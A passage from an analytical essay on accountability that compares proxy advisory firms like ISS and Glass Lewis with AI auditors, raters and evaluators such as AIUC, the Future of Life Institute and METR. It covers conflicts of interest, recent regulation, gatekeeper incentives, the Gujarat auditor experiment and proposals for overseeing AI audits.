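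### Conflicts, errors and one-size-fits-all advice

ISS advises investors on how to vote at companies' shareholder meetings and sells consulting to the same companies. The chip-equipment maker Axcelis complained that ISS opposed its share plan shortly before its annual meeting, then offered to help it model alternatives. Washington says companies commonly get a sales call from ISS's consultants after a disappointing vote. In effect, Calder can pay ISS for help in meeting criteria that another part of ISS writes and applies.

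ISS replies that a firewall keeps its analysts independent of its consultants. Tao Li tested this claim in a 2016 study that compared ISS's recommendations before and after Glass Lewis, which has no such consulting business, began to cover the same company. ISS became tougher on its likely consulting clients than on other companies, presumably because investors could now compare the two firms' advice and notice favours.

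Li's study is good evidence of past leniency. But ISS doesn't publish its client list, so Li treated the 1,000 largest companies in the Russell 3000 as likely clients, and something else about large companies might explain part of the result. If ISS published the list, researchers could settle the question fairly quickly.

Companies also complain about mistakes. The American Council for Capital Formation, a free-market think tank, found 107 filings from 2016 to 2018 in which companies disputed a recommendation. The companies alleged 39 factual errors, 51 analytical errors and 49 "material disputes". At 25,000 ballot items a year, that is about one alleged factual error for every 1,900 items. The real rate could be higher, since companies may not bother to file over small mistakes. In a 2024 survey by Washington's association, 14 of 52 respondents said they had asked ISS to correct or clarify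 a published report, but people with a complaint were probably more likely to answer.

The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents many of the firms' clients, replies that most alleged errors are disagreements about method. This seems true of many of them. In 2024, for example, Glass Lewis opposed a proposal by AtriCure, a medical device company, to protect its officers from some lawsuits, while ISS supported it, and neither firm had its facts wrong. But Glass Lewis gave the same recommendation to every client who used its standard policy, including those who would have agreed with AtriCure.

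Washington also objects that many guidelines have no evidence behind them. He describes a company whose bylaw matched more than 90% of similar bylaws but fell short of best practice in ISS's view. When the company asked why, a member of ISS's sales staff said that "for ISS, best practice is the preferred practice by ISS". The story is second-hand and comes from a critic, but a body that writes its own criteria could defend any of them in much the same way.

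Companies can't easily appeal to a more sympathetic firm, because ISS and Glass Lewis together hold more than 90% of the market. A new competitor would need to analyse thousands of companies before it could sell its first full subscription. The Justice Department raised these economies of scale as a barrier to entry in 2020, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Withdraws Longstanding Business Review Letter Issued To Institutional Shareholder Services*.

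### The law in late 2026

The SEC tried to regulate the advice directly in 2020 by treating a voting recommendation as a "solicitation" of shareholders' votes, which brought the firms under the rules for people who campaign for votes. To avoid having to follow all of those rules, a firm had to disclose its conflicts of interest, let the company concerned see the advice no later than clients did, and make sure clients could learn of the company's reply. Under new leadership, the SEC dropped the last two conditions in 2022.

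ISS had sued over the SEC's interpretation, and on 1 July 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled unanimously that voting advice is not a solicitation. A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026) explains that this removed the SEC's most direct means of regulating the firms. The SEC can still examine ISS, which has been a registered investment adviser for about 25 years, according to the Reuters journalist Ross Kerber. Glass Lewis gave up its registration but is reportedly moving towards registering again.

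In December 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order that accused proxy advisory firms of pursuing political agendas on climate and diversity. It told the SEC, the Labor Department and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to restrain the firms, but did not itself impose any duties on them. In April 2026 the Labor Department followed up with a statement that the firms may owe a legal duty to members of the pension plans they advise. A firm that breached this duty could face lawsuits.

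Texas had earlier passed Senate Bill 2337, which requires the firms to disclose when a recommendation rests on "nonfinancial factors" and to send adverse recommendations to the company when clients get them. Both firms sued, and a federal court blocked enforcement against them in August 2025, shortly before the law was due to take effect. The firms argue that the state may not impose burdens on advice against management that it does not impose on advice in favour of management. Kansas, Indiana, Kentucky and Oklahoma passed similar laws in 2026, and by November the firms had won injunctions against all of them except Kentucky's. All these rulings are preliminary, so the firms could still lose at trial.

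The antitrust pressure has also grown. In a 1987 letter, the Justice Department told ISS that it had no current intention of challenging its business, on the understanding that ISS would not advise on companies' operations. The department withdrew the letter on 5 August 2026, citing ISS's consulting and the two firms' market share. *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (Gerking, Folio and colleagues, 2026) points out that the withdrawal is not a finding that ISS broke the law. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission reportedly opened an investigation into both firms in November 2025, and that five states have sued ISS over its advice on sustainability. No court has yet ruled on the states' claims.

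### The end of the single recommendation

The firms' clients may change the business faster than regulators do. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm stopped using proxy advisory firms, and Wells Fargo cut ties with ISS. Together they manage about $7 trillion. JPMorgan now relies on its own staff and AI tools, while Wells Fargo uses an internal system built on technology from Broadridge, a company that distributes and processes shareholder votes, according to Mondaq's *Will Curbs On Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* (2026).

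AI weakens the economies of scale that the firms grew on. If software could read a company's documents for $5, the investor with 3,000 companies would spend $15,000 instead of $9 million. Someone would still have to choose a voting policy and check the software's work. Broadridge reports that its system extracts data with 95% accuracy before human review, which would leave many mistakes for people to catch.

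Glass Lewis is abandoning the single recommendation itself. It announced in October 2025 that it would end its standard "benchmark" policy in 2027, and most of its clients already used custom or specialised policies, according to Skadden's *Glass Lewis To End Benchmark Proxy Voting Policy* (2025). The benchmark will survive the spring 2027 season. From September 2027, clients are to choose among four perspectives, described in Gunderson Dettmer's *Glass Lewis Invites Comment On Proposed ‘Four Perspectives’ Proxy Voting Research Model* (2026):

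| Perspective | Strong financial performance | Women on boards of large and mid-sized companies in Europe and North America | When environmental and social issues count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Fundamentals | Earns more latitude on pay and governance | No numerical minimum | Only if harm to the company is demonstrable |
| Foundational Governance | Not formally considered | No numerical minimum | Only if harm to the company is demonstrable |
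| Global Stewardship | Not formally considered | For example, at least 30% | If likely to be financially material in that industry |
| Sustainability Focused | Not formally considered | For example, at least 30% | Also if the company has a material effect on the environment or society |

A company with excellent returns and a board that is 20% women could therefore satisfy one Glass Lewis perspective and fail another. If clients spread themselves across all four perspectives, no board could satisfy them all and each would have less influence, but if most choose Foundational Governance, it will in effect become the new benchmark.

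Meridian, which advises companies on pay, expects the end of Glass Lewis's benchmark recommendations to have little effect on pay votes and director elections, because the four reports largely match how clients already vote (*Glass Lewis Ending Benchmark Vote Recommendations Next Fall*, 2026). ISS still issues benchmark recommendations but has also launched research services without them, according to Governance Intelligence's *Glass Lewis to ditch ‘benchmark’ or ‘house’ policies from 2027* (2025).

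The SEC has meanwhile proposed two changes, neither yet final, that would give the firms less to analyse. In September 2026 it proposed to rescind the federal rule that lets shareholders put proposals on a company's ballot, leaving the matter to state law and company rules. In November it proposed to limit detailed pay disclosure to the chief executive and the chief financial officer, as Goodwin's *SEC Releases Highly Anticipated Proposal To Reform Executive Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) explains.

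On 2 December 2026 the SEC also reminded advisers that they and their clients can agree not to vote at all. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said that voting every share had become "almost an unwritten rule" (SEC (2026)). The guidance is aimed mainly at index funds and other passive strategies and also permits "mirror" voting, in which a fund copies how other shareholders vote, according to K&L Gates' *Proxy Voting Gets An Opt-Out Button* (2026).

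This could increase the firms' influence, which their critics want to reduce. Suppose 15% of the votes at Calder come from investors who automatically follow ISS and 25% come from large index funds. If the index funds stop voting, the followers' share rises to 15 / 75 = 20%. If the index funds mirror the other shareholders instead, they copy the followers' votes along with everyone else's. ISS would lose influence only if enough of its automatic followers stopped voting too.

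## To whom AI auditors, raters and proxy advisory firms answer

Suppose ISS misreads the pay plan at Calder Pumps, the imaginary manufacturer, and a director loses her seat as a result. She can ask ISS for a correction, but ISS works for investors and generally has no legal duty to explain itself to her. Mistral has a similar problem with the Future of Life Institute, which gave it an F. Unlike ISS, the Institute has no paying clients who can demand an explanation.

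Critics see the proxy advisory firms as policymakers with no democratic mandate, according to Lux and colleagues. The people who write criteria for AI companies are not elected either. Whether they are less accountable than ISS depends largely on what "accountable" means.

### What accountability requires

People often call an organisation accountable simply to praise it. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), gives a narrower definition that outsiders can check. He treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning the person or body the actor has to answer to. His seven elements come down to four conditions:

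1. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum.
2. The forum can question the actor.
3. The forum can pass judgment.
4. The actor may face consequences.

The duty can be informal, and so can the consequences, such as bad press that ends a career. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, so an auditor whose clients have never had reason to complain can still be accountable to them.

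The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. A national audit office usually can't punish a ministry for wasting money, but parliament can use the office's report to put pressure on the minister. METR has a similar role when it reports on a developer, because customers or officials decide what to do about the report. The developer is the actor in that relationship, but METR is also an actor, and its accountability depends on whether anyone can make it answer for the report.

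Bovens distinguishes accountability from consultation because people account for what they have already done. Corporate security leaders advise AIUC on its standard, and ISS surveys investors and companies before it updates its guidelines. Both practices may improve the criteria, but neither gives the people consulted a right to ask later why a certified agent leaked patient records or why a recommendation was wrong.

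### Independence, transparency and legitimacy

A body can be independent, transparent or legitimate without being accountable. It is independent if the people it judges can't influence its judgment, transparent if outsiders can see what it did and why, and legitimate if the people affected accept its right to judge.

An American criminal jury is independent, and most people accept its right to decide. But it is not accountable, because it gives no reasons and jurors face no penalty for an honest mistake. The head of Larkspur's internal audit team has to explain her work to the chief executive, who can dismiss her, so she is accountable but not independent of the company she audits.

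The Future of Life Institute was transparent but not very accountable when it kept DeepSeek in its latest ranking. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the Institute selected companies in April 2026. The Institute kept it for one more edition because of the company's sustained investment in research, explained this in its report, and then gave it an F. Anyone can read the reason for the exception, but DeepSeek couldn't make the Institute defend it. A journalist could ask about it, and embarrassing coverage would count as a consequence under Bovens's definition, but the Institute could decline to answer.

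The proxy advisory firm ISS is accountable to its clients, who can question it and cancel their contracts, but many boards and Republican officials don't see its level of influence as legitimate.

### Four bodies compared

| | AIUC (certifier) | Future of Life Institute (rating body) | METR (evaluator) | ISS (proxy advisory firm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Vendors; venture investors | Donors | Donors, including a British government institute; a small EU contract; free tokens from developers | Institutional investors; companies that buy consulting |
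| Who can dismiss it | A vendor, by leaving the scheme | No company it rates | A developer, by ending its access | Each client, by cancelling |
| Who can override it | A buyer, by rejecting the certificate | Anyone, by ignoring the grade | A developer, by releasing the model anyway | Each client, on every vote |
| How to contest a result | A vendor can fix the product and repeat the tests | Companies can supply evidence before grading | Companies can comment on a draft and request redactions | Companies can request corrections |
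| Who can sue | Vendors and policyholders, under their contracts | A company that can prove a damaging falsehood | The same, or a developer whose secrets it leaked | Clients, under their contracts; the SEC can also bring a case |
| Who checks accuracy | Auditors that AIUC accredits; insurers, if claims arrive | Outside reviewers grade the evidence, but nobody verifies what companies report | Developers, and researchers who can see the published evidence | Clients, the companies it judges and, to a limited extent, the SEC |
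| What it must disclose | What insurance law and its contracts require | Annual tax return | Annual tax return; conflicts of interest, under its own policy | Filings with the SEC; methods and conflicts, under EU rules |
| What stays private | Apparently, its share of insured losses | Individual reviewers' grades | Redacted passages | Its list of consulting clients |

ISS has the most formal accountability of the four. A 2017 EU directive requires proxy advisory firms to publish the main features of their methods and to tell clients promptly about conflicts of interest. The industry also has a voluntary code. In 2020 it set up a committee of investors, academics and company representatives to review how the firms apply the code.

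In 2013 ISS paid $300,000 to settle SEC charges that it had failed to protect its clients' confidential votes. An employee had accepted meals and event tickets in exchange for telling an outside firm how clients were voting. The case did not concern whether ISS's recommendations were right.

The list of ISS's consulting clients is harder for outsiders to obtain. Tao Li, who studied whether ISS favoured those clients, had to guess who they were. Lux and colleagues report that a confidentiality agreement with ISS barred him from using the list in his research. ISS could therefore keep the best available evidence out of a study of its own conflict of interest.

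METR names many of its donors, including the UK's AI Security Institute, so British voters have very indirect influence over METR through the ministers who fund that institute. However, METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says its confidentiality policy covers funding and relationships with developers, as well as access to unreleased models. The policy sorts this information into six levels, from public to known only to a small group inside METR. There are good reasons to protect a developer's secrets, but a forum can't question METR about a relationship if it doesn't know the relationship exists.

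The rows on accuracy and lawsuits show how little anyone can do about a wrong grade. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. If Larkspur made up its whistleblowing policy, the reviewers would probably grade it as if it were real. By contrast, the first Foundation Model Transparency Index let companies contest their scores, so donor or university funding doesn't prevent a rater from hearing appeals.

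A company that sues an American rater has to prove more than that the rater was wrong. In 1970 the magazine *Consumer Reports* wrote that instruments heard through a Bose loudspeaker seemed to wander around the room. Bose sued, and the trial judge found the description false. But the Supreme Court ruled for the magazine's publisher in 1984 because Bose hadn't shown that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. A letter grade would be even harder to challenge in court because it is largely an opinion.

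The same auditor can also answer to different bodies for different work. When Schellman certifies companies under ISO/IEC 42001, it answers to ANAB, an American accreditation body, and it was the first firm ANAB accredited to do this. The standard for such certifiers covers independence, confidentiality and procedure, according to ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*. For AIUC-1 work, Schellman answers to AIUC and may have to criticise AIUC's own tests.

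### When reputation keeps an auditor honest

Corporate lawyers have a theory of when outsiders hired by a company will stand up to it. They call such an outsider a gatekeeper, because she can stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate. For example, a company needs an accountant to sign its accounts before it can sell shares to the public. Katja Langenbucher's *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) reviews this theory and applies it to firms that check whether AI companies comply with the law.

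The theory starts from reputation. A gatekeeper works for many clients and would gain little from helping one of them cheat, but could lose the trust of all of them. If *g* is what she gains by pleasing one client, *q* is the chance that outsiders discover it, and *R* is what she then loses, honesty pays when

*g* < *qR*.

Suppose two audit firms each earn $20 million a year and would lose half of it if caught doing a bad audit. If outsiders discover 5% of bad audits, the expected loss from each one is $500,000. The first firm has 200 clients that pay $100,000 each, so it would expect to lose more from a bad audit than it would gain by keeping the client. The second has four clients that pay $5 million each, so a bad audit that kept one of them would be worth the risk. Reputation alone won't keep the second firm honest unless outsiders discover at least half of its bad audits.

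An auditor of frontier developers would be more like the second firm, because there are so few frontier developers. AIUC can sell certificates to hundreds of vendors, so it is closer to the first.

Reputation also fails to keep auditors careful if outsiders can't see their mistakes. Langenbucher notes that critics have raised this problem with several kinds of financial gatekeeper, and it is probably worse in AI safety. If an auditor wrongly approves Larkspur's safeguards against biological weapons, nobody may notice until someone tries to build one. New audit firms also have less reputation to lose. Consulting fees can make even an established firm more accommodating, and ISS has a version of this problem.

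METR doesn't charge developers, but it needs the access they grant, which can act as *g*. In its early 2026 risk assessment, METR offered companies a "silent exit" option, presumably so they could drop out without bad publicity. Its staff sometimes left out unflattering claims, and some redactions removed supporting details without a note in the text. METR disclosed these compromises itself, to its credit, but readers can't judge how much they mattered.

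Evaluators disagree about whether to accept payment. METR doesn't accept compensation for its risk assessments. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as in more established industries, and Apollo relies on a policy to manage conflicts of interest. Apollo has a point, because donors may not want to fund hundreds of audits a year. Under METR's arrangement, it doesn't depend on developers for fees, but it still depends on them for access.

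The law could increase *R* by letting injured outsiders sue. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on an accounting firm's certificate for a company that turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court refused to hold the accountants liable to the lender for mere negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo worried about liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Langenbucher finds that American and German law still give investors only limited claims against auditors, even after the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard.

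Cardozo's worry applies even more strongly to AI, since a misused model could hurt people who have never heard of the company or its auditor. Langenbucher opposes strict liability, which would make AI gatekeepers pay even if they had been careful. Currently, most people harmed by a bad AI audit would struggle to sue the auditor.

Some influential private bodies are not gatekeepers in this sense. Calder can pay its chief executive without ISS's approval, and Mistral can release a model with a grade of F. Illinois will come closer to creating gatekeepers in 2028, when it will require large developers to have an audit. But a developer that dislikes one auditor's approach can hire another, so one auditor's refusal won't stop it for long.

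### The case that AI bodies are less accountable

The argument that AI auditors and raters are less accountable than proxy advisory firms has four premises:

1. A proxy advisory firm's clients can reject each recommendation.
2. They bear part of the cost if the advice is bad.
3. The company under examination often chooses its AI auditor.
4. People exposed to the risks of AI have no vote on what the auditors and raters do.

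Clients of proxy advisory firms are free to vote against their recommendations, but many don't use that freedom. Some investors vote as ISS recommends almost automatically, rarely judging the recommendation first. Leaving is a stronger sanction, and JPMorgan's asset-management arm did so when it dropped the proxy advisory firms. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had already accused them of supplying inaccurate data and having undue influence. But few investors can afford to replace ISS with their own staff and software.

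Buyers of AI products can also reject a certificate. A hospital that distrusts AIUC can run its own tests on the agent or choose another vendor, so the first premise doesn't clearly distinguish the two industries.

The second premise is weaker than it sounds because each investor's share of the cost is so small. A fund with 0.1% of Calder would lose only $10,000 if a wrong recommendation cost the company $10 million. If there is a 2% chance that the recommendation is wrong and a 1% chance that the fund's vote decides the outcome, checking it is worth

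$10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = $2.

An analyst who spends an afternoon on it might cost $500. The fund's staff could reasonably vote as ISS advises and go home.

Suppose a hospital relies on a certificate for its billing agent, and a leak of patient records would cost it $2 million. If there is a 2% chance that the certificate missed a serious flaw, the expected loss is $40,000. The hospital also decides alone whether to buy the agent, so it can act on its own test results without being outvoted. A $5,000 test might well be worth the money.

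AI buyers have a better reason than most investors to hold the adviser to account for harms like this. They have a weaker reason than most investors if the agent helps someone start a pandemic, because the hospital would bear only a tiny part of the total harm and its purchasing department has no budget for preventing pandemics.

The third premise is mostly true of auditors and certifiers. Vendors choose to apply for AIUC-1, and Illinois lets developers pick their auditors. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* points out that a vendor has to use an accredited auditor, but it can still choose among those on the list. Brundage and colleagues add that developers usually give outsiders non-public access under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees.

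*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the case of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it and controlled how the results became public, and public accounts of the audit conflicted. A company with that control may use even a careful audit to hide deeper problems.

Proxy advisory firms can also earn money from the companies they assess. Garmin, which makes navigation devices, told the SEC that one such firm, ISS, had given it a poor governance assessment with little explanation. According to Lux and colleagues, Garmin understood that it would have to pay a substantial consulting fee for useful guidance. An AI developer can often replace an auditor it dislikes with a more lenient one, but Garmin couldn't replace ISS. The companies that the Future of Life Institute grades neither choose nor pay it.

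The fourth premise is true, but Calder also gives votes only to shareholders, not to the employees and neighbours whom a badly run pump factory could hurt. A retired teacher whose pension fund owns Calder shares has an indirect claim, because the fund has legal duties to her and can question ISS. Members of the public have no comparable intermediary when a private AI rater makes a mistake.

Donors can question a rater and stop giving, but they don't necessarily want what the public wants. People who donate because they fear AI may prefer alarming findings, which would create a bias in the opposite direction from an auditor's wish to please its client. Some raters may not need to please their donors either. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. A gift that size protects a rater from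 pressure by companies, but it also gives donors less power to influence the rater by withholding money later.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum (*elizabethbarnes's quick takes*) that METR would take donations from developers' employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses such donations. The new rule is better, but METR set both rules without a public vote.

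The argument succeeds for catastrophic risks but is weak for ordinary product failures, where a buyer has both the motive and the freedom to check. It is stronger against certifiers and auditors when the issue is who chooses them, and stronger against raters when the issue is who can question them.

### The case that AI bodies face more discipline

The opposite argument is that AI raters publish their methods, can't force anyone to care about a grade, and have several rivals, whereas ISS and Glass Lewis share nearly the whole American market for proxy advice. An AI rater that repeatedly made bad judgments would presumably lose its audience before it could do much damage.

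Published methods do help critics. Anyone can convert the Future of Life Institute's letter grades into numbers and find that Alibaba Cloud moves ahead of Z.ai. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* quotes a description of AIUC-1 as open source, so rivals and researchers can at least study the requirements. But ISS publishes its guidelines too. The most useful information for checking AI bodies, such as individual reviewers' grades or the failure rates of certified products, often stays private. Bovens stresses that even complete openness only gives a forum the information it needs to do its work.

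Competition can make evaluators stricter or more lenient, depending on who chooses them. Competition from Glass Lewis seems to have made ISS tougher on its likely consulting clients, who couldn't choose which firm's advice investors read.

In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch gained market share, the ratings issued by its older rivals, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, rose and became worse at predicting default. Bond issuers pay for ratings and can switch agencies, so a strict agency risks losing customers to a lenient one.

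Neither the Future of Life Institute nor SaferAI needs business from the companies it rates, so they compete more like ISS and Glass Lewis. More raters of this kind should make errors easier to spot. AIUC and its rivals compete more like the credit rating agencies. If Larkspur can choose among five certifiers and its customers can't tell them apart, it will probably choose the one that is easiest to satisfy.

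Companies' freedom to ignore a grade is also a reason to supervise raters less, but mainly while the raters have little influence. Companies lose this freedom as more people rely on the rating. If half of all hospitals refused to buy from a developer graded D or lower, Mistral could no longer ignore an F, and having no way to appeal it would become a serious problem.

METR's position has changed in much this way. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early evaluations as informal pilots and said it had no formal arrangements or access commitments from developers. It was reasonable to expect little formal accountability from a group doing informal experiments. METR staff now work inside Anthropic, and officials and investors may rely on what they find, or fail to find, there, so the same informality would be harder to defend.

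### If customers hired the auditor, or boards hired ISS

Both arguments depend heavily on who hires the judge. Two thought experiments change this and leave the rest alone.

In the first, 100 hospitals that use Larkspur's model jointly hire an auditor for $2 million, or $20,000 each. The hospitals write the questions, receive the full report and can replace the auditor if she does bad work. Raji and colleagues would call this a second-party audit, one done by a customer or someone it hires, typically to check that a supplier is meeting its contract.

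The auditor now answers to people who rely on her work, and Larkspur can't threaten to hire someone more lenient. She still needs Larkspur to give her access. If the hospitals account for 30% of its revenue, it probably will, but at 1% it may tell them to buy elsewhere. Other hospitals may also wait for the results without paying. And a hospital that has spent $5 million building its systems around Larkspur's model might prefer an auditor who doesn't find serious problems.

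The larger problem is that the hospitals would ask about their own risks. Raji and colleagues give the example of companies that sell policing algorithms. These companies put the needs of police departments first, although the people being policed may want something different. An auditor hired by the police could be fully accountable to them and never consult those people. Similarly, the hospitals might check every safeguard for patient records and leave out the tests for biological weapons. Changing who hires the auditor fixes the third premise of the first argument but not the fourth.

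In the second experiment, Calder's board hires a proxy advisory firm to judge its own pay plan and sends the report to shareholders. The shareholders still have votes, can still reject the recommendation, and still lose money if the advice is bad, but the board, rather than the shareholders, can now dismiss the firm.

Suppose that 20% of pay plans are bad. A firm hired by investors approves every good plan and 10% of the bad ones. Of the plans it approves, the share that is bad is

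0.02 / (0.80 + 0.02) ≈ 2.4%.

A firm hired by boards approves every good plan and 90% of the bad ones, so the share is

0.18 / (0.80 + 0.18) ≈ 18.4%.

A shareholder who already knew that one plan in five was bad learns almost nothing from the second firm's report, because the chance that the plan is bad is still nearly one in five after she reads it.

Before a takeover, a board usually pays an investment bank for a "fairness opinion" on the price, and shareholders rarely see a bank call the price unfair. Boards keep buying these opinions partly because they help directors show a court that they took advice. A document can therefore keep selling after it has stopped being informative, as long as somebody needs it on file. A hospital that asks AI vendors for a certificate but never reads the audit report creates the same kind of market for certifiers.

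## Ways to make private standard-setters more answerable

Since 1996, plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution control board. At one time, the board barely read these reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for a report on average, but taking all the measurements at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers.

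This is a severe form of the auditee-pays problem. If a plant can replace its auditor next year, a reputation for leniency helps the auditor get work. Gujarat's rules looked strict on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Illinois will also let AI developers choose their auditors, but it won't certify those auditors.

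### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants in two industrial regions and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
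2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

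Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they probably looked more believable than very low ones. Under the new system, the rate of false reports was 23 percentage points lower, a reduction of about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants that didn't pay them. The improvement therefore came mainly from the terms of the job rather than from the selection of more honest auditors.

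Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report. Few studies of auditing measure its effect on the harm that audits are meant to prevent.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support each other. For example, repeating the readings does little good if lenient auditors still get more work, and random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to cover the measurements.

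### What would work for AI audits

Paying auditors from a central fund would be the easiest change to copy. Six frontier developers could each contribute $10 million a year, which is very little for companies that raise tens of billions. But auditors would still depend on developers for access, as METR does even though it takes no fees from them. In Gujarat, a plant that refused an audit risked closure, and developers would need a similar duty to admit the auditor assigned to them.

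Random assignment would be harder because there are so few auditors. In the Gujarat study, 42 firms were auditing plants in the first year. If three organisations can audit Larkspur, but one advises its main competitor and another has just hired two of Larkspur's engineers, only one is left to assign. Even so, Larkspur couldn't dismiss an auditor whom an official had chosen, and this may be much of the benefit.

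Repeating the work is practical only for some claims. An engineering college can measure the smoke from the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment. Similarly, a second AI auditor can count how many people can access Larkspur's model weights, or rerun a test on the same version of a model. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether Larkspur's monitoring is "adequate". If the first auditor's pay depended on agreeing with the second, she would have a reason to write whatever she expected the second to say.

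More honest audits might also affect AI developers less than they affected the Gujarat plants, because the plants were responding to a regulator that already punished the worst offenders. The Illinois fines, by contrast, are small for a frontier developer. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

When they published the study in 2013, they knew of no law anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Most of the proposals for AI would leave the developer paying, directly or indirectly, but they differ in who would write the criteria and who could remove the writers:

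| Proposal | Who would write the criteria | Who could remove the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Board that oversees auditors | The board, with government approval | The agency that appoints the board |
| Audit standards board | Its expert members | Whoever appoints them; a regulator could also stop recognising the standards |
| Licensed private verifiers | The government sets the goal, and each verifier chooses its methods | The government, by revoking a licence; a developer, by switching |
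| Industry body | Member companies and the staff they fund | The members, or a government overseer if there is one |
| Liability insurance | Insurers | Developers, by switching; insurance regulators, by revoking a licence |
| Professional codes | An association of auditors | Its members, or the state if it licenses the profession |
| Government audit | A public agency, under a law | Elected politicians |

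### A board that oversees auditors

After the accounting fraud at Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. It is a private nonprofit that decides which firms may audit listed American companies, inspects their audits and can fine them. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its rules, and it removed the board's chairman in 2021.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This board could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval over its standards. They also want companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good AI audits are, which could begin before any law passes.

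The best argument for such a board is that its inspectors could read an auditor's working papers, which the buyers and investors who rely on the audit never see. In 2023 the PCAOB's inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. They deliberately pick some riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, that figure is high for a profession the board had supervised for two decades.

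The main objection is that the board would oversee auditors without changing who hires them. Three former SEC chairmen supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress left the requirement out of the 2002 law.

An oversight board would also recruit from the same few experts as the auditors. Even in accounting, which has far more experts, KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of which KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. The firm paid $50 million to settle the matter in 2019. The board would hesitate to ban an auditor if only three organisations could audit a frontier developer.

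AI has no such board yet. California's register of AI auditors, due in 2029, will do part of the job.

### An audit standards board

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and colleagues proposed a board with the narrower job of writing the methods for AI audits and revising them as the technology changes. They argue that publishing more separate standards could do harm, because companies would face many inconsistent ones and ignore them.

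A board like this could settle what the Illinois law means by "generally accepted auditing standards". If a respected board decided how many access logs an auditor must read, Larkspur would gain little by looking for an auditor who reads fewer.

But a standards board can't make anyone follow its standards, and people with power over it may press it to weaken them. Independent trustees appoint the members of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules. Even so, in March 2009 members of Congress pressed its chairman to relax the rules on how banks valued troubled assets, and the board did so three weeks later. Frontier developers could put similar pressure on an AI standards board, especially if they employed most of the people qualified to sit on it.

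Work on the content of such standards has begun without a board. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, says the institute will work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, but isn't seeking to impose requirements.

### Licensed verifiers that compete

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from a licensed regulator but can choose which one. Fathom has turned a similar idea into model legislation.

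The FRONTIER Act is the main federal proposal of this kind. Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, says it would set one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. Competing verifiers would develop their own methods, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate.

Supporters of private standard-setting have a good argument that verifiers can update tests faster than legislators can. Suppose the law required a particular test for hacking ability, and every new model passed it within a year. Congress might need several years to change the law, but a verifier could replace the test with a better one in a week and use it to try to win customers.

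AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, who could then win customers by being lenient. The threat of losing a licence helps if the government can recognise bad work, but when the disasters in question are rare, recognising it from results alone might take decades.

For example, suppose a careful verifier keeps a developer's risk of disaster at 1% a year, while a careless one lets it rise to 2%. The chances of getting through ten years without a disaster are

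0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% with the careful verifier, and

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% with the careless one.

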